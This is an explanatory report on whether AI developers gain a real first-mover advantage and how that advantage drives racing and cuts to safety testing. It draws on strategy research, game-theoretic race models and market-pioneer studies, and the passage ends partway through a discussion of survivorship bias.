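# First-mover advantage in AI and the incentive to race

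## What a first-mover advantage is and why it matters for AI races

A first-mover advantage is the extra profit, market share or power that an actor gets by arriving earlier than its rivals, other things being equal. Business researchers have argued about the idea for decades. It matters for AI because companies and governments that build advanced AI often explain their hurry by saying that whoever arrives first will keep the lead, so no one can risk slowing down.

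If that is right, the large returns to arriving first push developers to take less care over safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how. Testing a system takes time, and so does studying its likely effects or holding back a release until the results are in. The more a company values being first, the more it loses by waiting. Suppose several companies are in the same market, each wants to place as high as possible, and one cuts its testing to go faster. The others can now expect to finish lower, so they have a reason to cut their testing too. They may all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom on safety. The same pressure exists without a finishing line, when companies merely want to stay ahead of each other month after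 month.

Later work states the worry more strongly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds that each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if every party places enormous value on being first, the race would probably leave less time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

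This argument assumes that AI has a first-mover advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the advantage may be weak or absent, in which case companies gain less from speed and have less reason to race. They presented their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which the advantage is at least moderate. Whether the AI industry fits those scenarios is an empirical question.

### First at what?

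In the AI industry, a model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date, and a frontier developer is a company whose models are at or near it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model is released when people outside the company can first use it, whether in a chat application, through paid access from their own software, or by downloading it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets outsiders compare models. A lead is the time, in weeks or months, that a rival needs to match what the leader can do today. People often estimate it by noting when a rival's released model reaches the leader's benchmark score.

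That method misses the period when a developer's staff have a model before the public does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) treats this lag as important in its own right, because a longer lag lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

The word "first" is also ambiguous. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, ask whether it means first to create the technology, first to sell a product, or first to develop the market. By the usual convention, a pioneer is the first firm to sell in a new product category, whether or not it ever led the market. But many technologies, such as hard disks and memory chips, arrive in generations, and each generation can have a different pioneer. AI models also come in generations, so the same company can be the pioneer in chatbots and a follower in a newer kind of model.

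Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010) ties the concept to economic profit and notes that many studies look at market share or survival instead because these are easier to measure. However, a firm can survive for a long time or hold a large market share and still earn little profit.

The phrase "other things being equal" is important in the definition because a pioneer may have other advantages too. Samsung entered several generations of memory chips first and did well out of it, but Lieberman and Montgomery point out that it already had the technical skill to get there first. Comparing Samsung with its slower rivals therefore can't show how much of its success came from timing and how much from skill. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a remedy from the strategy researchers Richard Makadok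 and Kubilay Cirik, which is to compare the pioneer's results with how it would have fared had it not gone first. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, but it is still the right comparison. It is easy to forget in AI, where the companies at the frontier also have unusually large amounts of money and computing power.

### Where an advantage could come from

The standard account comes from Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, which names three sources.

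AI companies most naturally invoke technological leadership as a first-mover advantage. A firm that starts early gets early experience in production, which lowers its costs, and it may win patents or reach the next discovery sooner. Surveys of industrial firms suggest that learning and lead time usually protect an innovator better than patents do. But this protection is weakest where technology moves fast, because a rival can go straight to a better design without first matching the pioneer's.

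An early firm can also take scarce assets before anyone else wants them: raw materials, good locations, or a place in buyers' minds. Kellogg Insight's *The Second-Mover Advantage* (2013) gives the example of Coca-Cola, a brand so familiar that buyers judge every other cola against it. For AI, Askell and colleagues list hardware, data and research talent as assets that could become scarce. Talent is a more doubtful case, since employees can leave. Lieberman judges in his encyclopedia entry that taking scarce resources early sounds appealing in theory but seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

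The remaining source of first-mover advantage in the 1988 paper is switching costs, which are the money, time and lost work that a customer bears when changing supplier. A customer who has trained staff on one product and bought software to go with it will want a good reason to switch, so a later entrant has to spend more to win that customer. Some sellers create switching costs on purpose, as airlines do with frequent flyer programmes.

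Ten years later, Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects to the list. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless if only one person has one. A pioneer gets the first chance to gather users, who then attract more users. According to UCLA Anderson Review, network effects make a popular platform hard to dislodge but also make going first riskier, because it is hard to predict what people will want from a new kind of platform and a wrong guess is difficult to correct.

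Multihoming, which means using several competing suppliers at the same time, weakens both switching costs and network effects. For example, a driver might take passengers from two ride-hailing apps. Similarly, a software company that splits its requests between two AI models can try a newcomer's model without dropping either one. The pioneer may keep that customer for years but lose most of the customer's business.

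Lieberman and Montgomery also suggest, as a rule of thumb, being suspicious when somebody claims a first-mover advantage without naming a mechanism that could produce it. The rule suits AI well, because the prediction that whoever gets there first will keep the lead is right only if at least one of these mechanisms, or a new one, is strong enough to hold off rivals.

### What latecomers gain

The same 1988 paper lists the advantages of entering later. A follower can benefit from the pioneer's investments and enter once the main uncertainties are resolved. It may also profit from a change in technology that opens a new way into the market, or from the pioneer's slowness to adapt.

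Imitation is cheaper than invention. In studies reviewed in Lieberman and Montgomery's 2012 chapter, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of what they cost the pioneer, and had duplicated 60 percent of them within four years. Knowledge leaks when employees change jobs, when researchers publish, and when competitors take a product apart. Another study in the chapter, of 46 major innovations, found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. Faster entry matters because a pioneer's advantage grows with the time it has the market to itself and fades after that, as Lieberman and Montgomery concluded from a decade of studies in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998).

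Followers also get to see what buyers want. When the drug company Glaxo launched its ulcer drug Zantac in the early 1980s, the company that sold the first ulcer drug had already taught doctors and patients what such a drug was for. Glaxo could concentrate on making a better one, with fewer side effects, and within a few years Zantac was the best-selling prescription drug in the world. Askell and colleagues add that a company that comes later knows more about how regulators will treat it, a benefit that bears on AI in particular.

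Even a well-run pioneer may lose its lead when the technology changes. Docutel made the original automatic teller machines but was sidelined once banks needed computer systems that could transfer funds electronically. In other cases the pioneer sees the change coming but hesitates because the new product would reduce sales of its old one, a concern that a newcomer doesn't have.

Whether pioneers or latecomers win depends on the market. According to Kellogg Insight, pioneers do better when a product category has a short life, when switching is expensive, or when quality is largely a matter of taste, as with champagne. Latecomers do better when imitation is cheap and buyers can judge quality by objective standards. AI models seem to meet conditions on both sides. A model's commercial life is short, which favours whoever sells it first, but benchmarks and prices let buyers compare a newcomer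 with the leader as soon as it is released. Lieberman, who has studied the subject for nearly four decades, says only that being first is better in some circumstances.

### Three questions that people run together

Suppose that on 1 March a company called Alder launches the first AI system that can keep a firm's accounts without human help. On 1 July, a rival called Birch launches an equally good system. Alder makes a profit of $10 million a month while it is alone in the market. After Birch arrives, each company makes a profit of $3 million a month.

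A first mover's survival is a poor measure of whether going first was a good decision. Survival is a common measure in studies of older markets, which have found that pioneers fail fairly often. But Alder might no longer exist in ten years because its founders sold it to a larger company at a high price, as many start-ups hope to do, or it might still exist but have only a handful of customers.

A company that enters a market first may stay in the lead for reasons other than having been first. Suppose Alder enters before Birch and is still the biggest seller ten years later. If Alder had better engineers and a larger sales force all along, it would have overtaken Birch even if it had entered second, so its lasting lead doesn't prove a first-mover advantage.

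Alder's engineers have noticed that the system sometimes invents an invoice, and they ask for another month of testing, which would move the launch to 1 April. On the figures above, Alder would then have the market to itself for three months instead of four and would lose $10 million. Everything after 1 July would stay the same. Management can weigh the $10 million against the cost of selling a system that invents invoices, and may well decide to wait.

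Small changes in the market can greatly change the cost of a delay. If switching is so hard that the customers who sign up in that month stay for years and bring in another $50 million, the delay costs $60 million. Or suppose that accountants will settle on whichever system comes out first, that being first is worth $2 billion, and that nobody knows Birch's launch date. If a month's delay cuts Alder's chance of being first from 70 to 40 percent, the expected loss is $600 million, before counting any lost sales. The $2 billion is the prize, the part of the total payoff that goes only to the winner. The 30 percentage points are the contest sensitivity, or how much a one-month head start raises an actor's chance of winning the prize.

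Alder could survive and lead for ten years in all of these versions, so its survival and leadership don't show whether the month was worth $10 million or $600 million. Moving first can also be profitable without lasting leadership. The market for software that fixed the year-2000 date problem had a known end, and no seller could hope to lead it for long, but Kellogg Insight uses it as an example of a market that rewards pioneers because most of the profit comes early.

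The incentive to race is the private gain from going faster when speed adds risk or leaves less time for safety work. Only the value of an extra month's lead bears directly on this incentive. Evidence on whether first movers survive or stay in the lead helps indirectly. If rivals catch up quickly and customers switch freely, a month's head start cannot be worth much more than a month's extra profit, unless the leader can use it to shut rivals out before they catch up.

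### The advantage that people believe in

Alder's managers do not know what the month is worth, so they have to act on a guess. Askell and colleagues make the same point about AI companies, which can decide how much to spend on safety based on what they expect their rivals to do and how likely they think they are to win. Companies can therefore end up racing because of a mistaken belief.

According to UCLA Anderson Review, business schools and consultants in the 1970s and early 1980s taught "be first" as an established rule, and few people checked whether it was true. In Lieberman and Montgomery's account, internet companies and their investors rushed into new markets in the 1990s without much thought about which mechanism would protect them once they got there. Their 1998 review also cites a study which found that managers in different countries hold very different views of how much being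 first is worth. This is only weak evidence that managers are getting it wrong, because the true advantage may also differ between countries.

Whether developers believe they are ahead or behind may also affect how safely they work. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, to test whether they responded to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or the state of the competition. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. A company's board may behave differently from people in an idealised game, but the result fits the idea that a developer who believes it is losing will cut corners.

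For governments, a first-mover advantage matters more for power than for profit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries and represents the first-mover advantage as a number from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Much of the policy debate is about how large that number is. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the case for fast, unregulated development relies on a "durable lead assumption" that an early advantage in AI will become a lasting geopolitical edge. People who hold this assumption cite the cost of data centres and export controls on advanced chips as reasons a lead would last. The paper responds that developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, which makes it easier for followers to compete.

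Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive advantage may require a lead of several capability levels, whereas advocates of racing seem to assume that, at some level of capability, a lead of one level is enough. A lead of several levels is harder to build when rival states can steal models or sabotage the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument makes a decisive lead less likely but doesn't rule it out.

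Whether the advantage is real or imagined affects what it would take to slow developers down. If a month's lead really is very valuable, a developer that waits makes a sacrifice and will want some assurance that others will wait too. If developers mistakenly believe it is, better evidence could be enough to slow them down. Askell and colleagues list correcting harmful misconceptions first among their proposals for cooperation.

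Seven cases give evidence of how much a head start is worth. Two come from outside the race to build the best model: the fate of pioneers in older product markets, and Amazon's early start in cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power over the internet. The other five are OpenAI's GPT-4 and the companies that caught up with it; OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and the model that followed it, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek; ChatGPT's competition with its rivals for customers; the prospect of AI systems that do AI research; and the times AI companies delayed or paused their work. These delays and pauses are the closest of the seven to Alder's extra month.

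## How large the advantage must be before racing pays

Alder's extra month of testing cost $10 million in one version of the example and $600 million in another, and skipping it risked, at worst, a batch of invented invoices. People who worry about an AI race fear a worse failure, one that ruins both the hurrying company and its rivals. Racing then pays only if the advantage is large enough for a better chance of winning to outweigh the risk of losing what the company already has.

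### A threshold for two firms

The arithmetic in this example is original to this report. Two equally capable firms, Alder and Birch, expect to finish at the same time. The winner gets a prize Π, and each firm also keeps an amount B, win or lose, as long as there is no disaster. A firm can hurry by skipping tests. If its rival stays careful, hurrying raises its chance of the prize from 1/2 to 1/2 + δ but adds a probability d of a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing.

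If both are careful, each can expect Π/2 + B. If only Alder hurries, it can expect (1 − d) × [(1/2 + δ) × Π + B]. Hurrying pays if the gamble is worth more than the careful course. Multiplied out, the condition is

(1 − d) × δ × Π > d × (Π/2 + B)

On the left is the extra chance of the prize, which is worth something only if no disaster happens. On the right is everything Alder could have expected by being careful, times the chance of losing it. Dividing both sides by (1 − d) × Π gives the threshold:

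δ > d/(1 − d) × (1/2 + B/Π)

If hurrying carries a 2 percent chance of disaster, and the loser's payoff (B) equals the winner's extra gain (Π), hurrying has to raise Alder's chance of winning by more than 3.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. If B is three times Π, the increase has to be more than 7.1 points. If the loser gets nothing, about 1 point is enough.

Only the ratio of the prize to B matters, not the prize's size in dollars. A trillion-dollar prize is therefore a poor argument for hurrying if the runner-up also does extremely well. Justifying a race requires showing that the winner gets much more than the others and that hurrying meaningfully improves the odds of winning.

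Suppose Birch is already hurrying and adds a separate 2 percent chance of disaster. Alder faces that danger whether or not it hurries, so the danger cancels out when Alder compares its two options. The threshold falls slightly, to d × (1/2 + B/Π), so a firm that would hurry against a careful rival will also hurry against a reckless one. When B equals Π, the threshold is 3.0 points instead of 3.1.

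The table shows what Alder can expect if Π and B are both $2 billion, d is 2 percent and hurrying adds 10 points.

| | Birch is careful | Birch hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is careful | $3.00 billion | $2.74 billion |
| Alder hurries | $3.14 billion | $2.88 billion |

Whatever Birch does, Alder does better by hurrying. The same is true for Birch, so both hurry, and each ends up with $2.88 billion instead of the $3.00 billion it would have had if neither hurried. Their head starts cancel, so each still has an even chance of the prize, but there are now two chances of disaster. Both firms are therefore worse off whenever both hurry, however large δ is.

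A mistaken belief can have the same effect. Suppose hurrying adds only 2 points but Alder's managers think it adds 10. Alder will then hurry when Birch is careful, which will cost it about $20 million in expected value.

The threshold accounts only for effects on the two firms. If a disaster would also hurt people who own no shares in either, d understates the harm, and firms will hurry when the public would want them to wait. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause than AI companies do.

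### When firms can choose how careful to be

Real companies can hurry to different degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; journal article 2016) models this by letting each team choose any safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the project has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects this risk, because no other team's system gets built.

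Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, and taking fewer precautions helps little. When μ is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on risk-taking, and in equilibrium the teams take no precautions.

How much a team minds losing also matters. Armstrong and his co-authors call this enmity and measure it from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that low enmity may mean that the first-mover advantage is weak. In the two-firm example, enmity is Π/(Π + B), so it is 1/2 when the prize equals what every survivor keeps and 1/4 when survivors keep three times the prize.

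If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The runner-up can always threaten to drop its precautions and overtake, so the leader cuts its own until overtaking is no longer worth the danger. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6, and at an enmity of 1/4 the leader can choose complete safety. In this model, a comfortable lead does give the leader time to be careful, as people who favour racing sometimes say. But when every team tries to build such a lead, the race stays close.

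Bova and colleagues use the model to study what happens if every firm promises to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose the winner must donate half, and each firm regards funding the chosen causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The promise makes winning and losing more alike. On their formula, effective enmity falls by 37.5 percent, and a leader that was cutting corners can raise its safety level by up to 60 percent.

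Information has a less obvious effect. Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues shows it, for full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2:

| What teams know | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing has no reason to think the race is especially close, so it gains little by taking more risk. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and two teams that know they are close will push each other to take more risk. Adding teams raises the risk in this table, but it doesn't always do so. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters enough, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team wins by gambling.

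Later work qualified the result about information. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) vary how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. They call this decisiveness, and it is close to contest sensitivity. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When rivals' capabilities are revealed, competitors may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and cut corners. A closely related paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, and that openness makes the race safer when small leads matter little. Whether AI companies should publish their progress therefore depends partly on how large the first-mover advantage is.

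Only the direction of each effect in the table applies to AI. The percentages are not forecasts, because they follow from a scoring rule in which each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and nobody knows what μ is for AI.

### What a month is worth in Gan's model

Gan extends the analysis by modeling the race over time. Three companies, or labs, compete through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and a larger share ends the period sooner. As in the two-firm example, surviving labs each keep B, one of them also gets Π, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys all of this value. Gan sets Π at three times B, so the prize's share of the industry's total value, written π,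 is one half.

A head start improves a lab's odds by a fixed multiple for each month:

odds against a rival = e^(κ × months ahead)

Here κ is the contest sensitivity. If κ is zero, the prize is awarded at random and arriving early doesn't help, while if it is very large, the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win. Gan's baseline is 0.075. At that value, a one-month lead improves a lab's odds of winning by about 8 percent, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

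Such a lab would agree to arrive a month later only if the delay removed enough danger. Going slower gives safety researchers longer to work before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous. Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole period into a cumulative hazard, where 0.12 corresponds to an 11 percent chance of catastrophe and 1.39 to a 75 percent chance. The hurdle is the smallest cut in cumulative hazard for which a lab would accept an extra month's delay.

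Start with what the lab gives up. Profits that come a month later are worth a little less, and Gan puts this discount, r, at 0.25 percent. The lab's chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it 2.5 percent of everything it can expect to receive. The month therefore costs the lab 2.75 percent. But the lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, since it is one of three and the others bear the rest. For the month to look worthwhile, the delay has to remove three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. With N labs, the hurdle is

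N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

If one rule slowed all the labs equally, each lab's chance of the prize would stay the same and all of the danger would be counted. The hurdle would then be r alone, 0.25 percent, so a racing lab demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay. Most of the difference comes from the prize, since a racing lab's hurdle would be 0.75 percent if κ were zero.

These are Gan's results for different values of κ, with the effect of a year's head start worked out from the odds formula:

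| Contest sensitivity | A year's head start multiplies the odds by | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the baseline | 1.6 | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 2.5 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | 6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. A weaker first-mover advantage (κ) would bring the labs much closer to this outcome even without a rule. Halving κ lowers the risk by 26 percentage points. Doubling it adds only 6, because every lab is by then putting 95 percent of its computing power into research, the most it can, with the other 5 percent reserved for safety.

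The weakness is that Gan chooses κ to fit an assumption instead of measuring it in a market. He assumes that racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research, then picks the κ that makes them do so. The 18 months and the 75 percent are also judgments, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model can therefore show what would follow from a large advantage, but it isn't evidence that the advantage is large. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and acknowledges that the calibration target largely determines the contest's 94 percent share of the gap between the racing hurdle and the common one.

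The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as his own lower case shows. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, and labs still spend half their computing power on research, the hurdle that fits their behaviour falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. With the same π, κ must then be about 0.01, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by 1.1 instead of 2.5. The first-mover advantage inferred from the same assumed behaviour is nearly eight times smaller, because a smaller prize is enough to explain racing when racing is less dangerous. Below a catastrophe risk of about 11.8 percent, labs would exceed the assumed speed even with no contest.

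The two-firm threshold depends on κ. With Gan's baseline κ and his ratio of Π to B, a month's head start raises a firm's chance of winning from 50 to 51.9 percent, and the firm would accept up to a 2.2 percent risk of disaster to get it. With κ at 0.01, the firm would accept a risk of only up to 0.3 percent.

Gan also asks how much of the extra risk comes from the prize and how much from labs ignoring the danger to others. In the baseline, removing the prize contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs are first made to count all the danger from their own research, removing the contest closes 39 percent of the gap. In the lower case, the figures are 69 and 20 percent. The two causes multiply each other, so the contest's share depends on which is removed first, and no single figure is right.

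### More competitors, and one that slows down

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The chance rises because each extra lab is another rival to take the prize from, and because each lab then takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, an industry divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

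This seemingly irrational result comes from the same cancellation as in the two-firm example. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Executives who warn of disaster while building the technology could be reasoning like this. They could also think the danger is low or have a high opinion of their own engineers, and the model offers no way to distinguish between these explanations.

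The two models differ on what happens if one firm holds back. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can credibly commit to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down as well, which may leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond less. When one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50 percent of computing power to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. When a lab holds back less than that, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with B and speed up if it is small. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize of exactly three times B, which is Gan's baseline. An accord that covers safety audits but not speed, such as the White House's of September 2026, doesn't change how large the advantage must be before racing pays.

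### Waiting for a rival to go first

All the models so far assume that a firm learns nothing by watching others. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) drop this assumption and find that competition can also make firms wait.

In this model, two firms each have a technology that may turn out to be unsafe, and each can launch it now or in the next period. The firm that launches first gets a larger share of the market. A firm that waits can run a limited trial, which gives an imperfect signal of whether its product is safe, and can see what happens to its rival. Since AI companies build their systems in similar ways, a rival's failure suggests that a firm's own product may also be unsafe. A firm can withdraw a product that proves unsafe, so the model covers bad launches but not a catastrophe that ends the game.

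If trials are very informative, a firm learns nothing from an early launch that it couldn't have learned more safely. In the case Choi and his co-authors study, where an early launch has a negative expected payoff in its own right, the two firms would make the most money together by waiting. They may both launch anyway, to keep the other from getting the early customers. The risk of such a rush rises with the size of the first-mover advantage and with the similarity of the two technologies. Similarity matters because getting in first is most valuable when both products turn out to be safe and the firms have to share a market.

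If trials are not very informative and the technologies are alike, each firm wants the other to launch first as a test case. Both may then hold back even when launching together would raise their joint profit. For a given first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues find that firms rush when the probability of an unsafe product is low, wait for one another when it is higher, and stay out altogether when it is higher still. For society, however, the best outcome is usually that nobody launches early when the possible harm is large and later payoffs don't count for too much more than present ones.

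In some cases, it is stable for both firms to rush and also stable for both to wait. If they race, each firm launches only because it expects the other to launch, and would wait if it expected the other to wait. The paper attributes this kind of race to a fear of missing out. This kind of race requires a smaller first-mover advantage than one in which launching is the better choice whatever the rival does, and a believable assurance from the rival that it will wait could end it.

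Choi and his co-authors assume that a first-mover advantage exists. They cite several possible sources, including user data that improves the next model and AI assistants that become harder to replace as they learn a customer's habits. These sources explain why an advantage might exist in AI, but not how large it would be.

Askell and colleagues concede that the first-mover advantage in AI may be weak or absent, and they cite research arguing that the benefits of moving late often outweigh those of moving first. If that holds for AI, δ could be negative, in which case a company that hurried would take on danger and worsen its own position.

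### Races without a finish line

The threshold formula doesn't explain why companies that expect no final victory may still race. Without a prize, Π is zero, so under the formula no improvement in the odds could justify hurrying. Askell and colleagues call a race with no final victory a perpetual race. They regard the idea that AI development has a definite endpoint as speculative, so the perpetual race may be the more realistic picture.

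In another invented example, two firms, Alder and Birch, each release a new model every three months. Each makes $50 million a month when their models are equally good. When one is ahead, it makes $70 million a month and the other makes $30 million. A firm can release a month early by cutting a month of testing, but its rival always catches up a month later.

Hurrying is still worth $20 million. Alder gains that amount if Birch is careful and avoids losing it if Birch hurries. If each firm's business is worth $5 billion, either would accept up to about a 0.4 percent risk of destroying it for the sake of a single month. If both took that risk at every release for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be 27 percent. Someone who studied the market afterward would find two firms of equal size and might conclude that there had never been a first-mover advantage worth racing for.

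*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models such a race mathematically. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, and the race has no finish line. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's, so β measures how much it hurts to fall behind. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle.

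In the simplest version, the danger jumps to a constant level once the leader crosses that line. If the level is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because racing is worth more to both of them. If it is above (1 − g) × α, endless racing by both firms is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between the two limits, either racing or a safe pace can be stable. Both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but if they are racing, neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

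When α is 2, g is 1/2 and the loss from falling behind is small (β = 0.2), firms can get stuck in a race that both regret at danger levels from 0.9 to 1.0. If β is 1, the range is 0.5 to 1.0. A larger loss from falling behind therefore lowers the danger level at which a safe pace first becomes possible, because firms gain less from advancing together, but it doesn't raise the level at which racing stops. This widens the range in which the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

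In that range, a small gain from racing can be enough to keep the race going. In one example from the paper, a firm with a slight lead faces a rival that will race whatever happens. Racing at once earns the leader 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit, 1.5 percent more than the 0.3396 it earns by slowing down until the rival catches up.

A longer race also gives firms more chances to reward or punish one another. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers that copy whichever strategy does well. Developers earn something in each round and a much larger prize at the end. Those that ignore safety move faster but risk losing everything. When the prize is close and ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off being safe once the risk of losing everything passes 33 percent, but safe behaviour spreads only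 if the risk is above 78 percent. When the prize is far away, the gains from each round matter more, and safe developers do much better, as do those that start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

This result suggests that a perpetual race need not be reckless. But it depends on developers being able to see how careful their rivals are, and on careless developers losing their own winnings. It is much easier for an AI company to observe when a competitor releases a model than how thoroughly the competitor tested it.

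The size of the gap between competitors also matters. Askell and colleagues cite economic research in which perpetual races tend to end with one firm firmly in the lead, and they note that a leader with a large gap behind it has less reason to trade safety for speed. This could happen in AI if being ahead helped a company get further ahead. The pressure to race is greatest while the gap is small, and easy switching between suppliers may sustain that pressure while also preventing anyone from winning. When customers can switch in an afternoon, being first gives a company no lasting protection, and it can lose them in the same month that it falls behind.

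## Market pioneers in fifty product categories

These models show how large a first-mover advantage would have to be for racing to pay, but not how large it usually is. Older markets offer some evidence, because their pioneers have had decades to succeed or fail. In the 1980s that evidence seemed to favour pioneers strongly. Much of it came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database researchers built from company surveys. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?*, pioneers in PIMS had an average market share of about 30 percent, compared with 19 percent for early followers and 13 percent for late entrants. The trade magazine *Advertising Age* also found that 19 of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923 were still leading in 1983.

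Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, marketing researchers at the University of Southern California, doubted that the companies in these studies were pioneers. So in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), they traced the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum to fax machines, to find out who had sold each product first.

### Finding the real pioneers

Golder and Tellis defined a pioneer, as is usual, as the first firm to sell in a product category, and a category as a group of products that buyers treat as substitutes. In mainframe computers, a team at the University of Pennsylvania built the first working machine, but the pioneer was Remington-Rand, which sold one to the US Census Bureau in 1951. IBM entered two years later and dominated the market by 1955.

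Golder and Tellis identified pioneers from what outsiders had written at the time, using 450 articles and 125 books. In 1967 the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's the "pioneer in restaurant franchising", though most people today would guess that the pioneer was McDonald's.

In 14 of the 50 categories, including soap, paint and flour, the product was so old that nobody could say who sold it first. The main results therefore come from the other 36. Of these, 17 were fairly recent consumer products, 12 came from the *Advertising Age* list, and 7 had a famous supposed pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid. The last two groups should have biased the sample in favor of pioneers, since Golder and Tellis chose them for their long-lasting leaders and famous first movers.

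Even so, 17 of the 36 pioneers (47 percent) had failed, meaning their brands were no longer sold in their categories. Pioneers had an average market share of 10 percent, with failures counted as zero, and only four still led their categories. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for just five years.

Golder and Tellis also looked at early leaders, the firms with the largest market share when each category began to grow. These firms entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the post-war categories. The table compares them with the pioneers in both kinds of study.

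| | Pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders resemble the PIMS "pioneers" much more than the real pioneers do. Golder and Tellis suspected that many of the companies in the earlier surveys were early leaders whose predecessors everyone had forgotten.

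### Dead firms and faulty memories

Companies that have gone out of business can't answer surveys, and a study of only the surviving ones will overstate how well pioneers do. This error is called survivorship bias. In Golder and Tellis's data, the 19 surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 percent, and including the 17 that had failed lowered the average to 10 percent. That drop accounts for about half of the difference between their result and that of PIMS.

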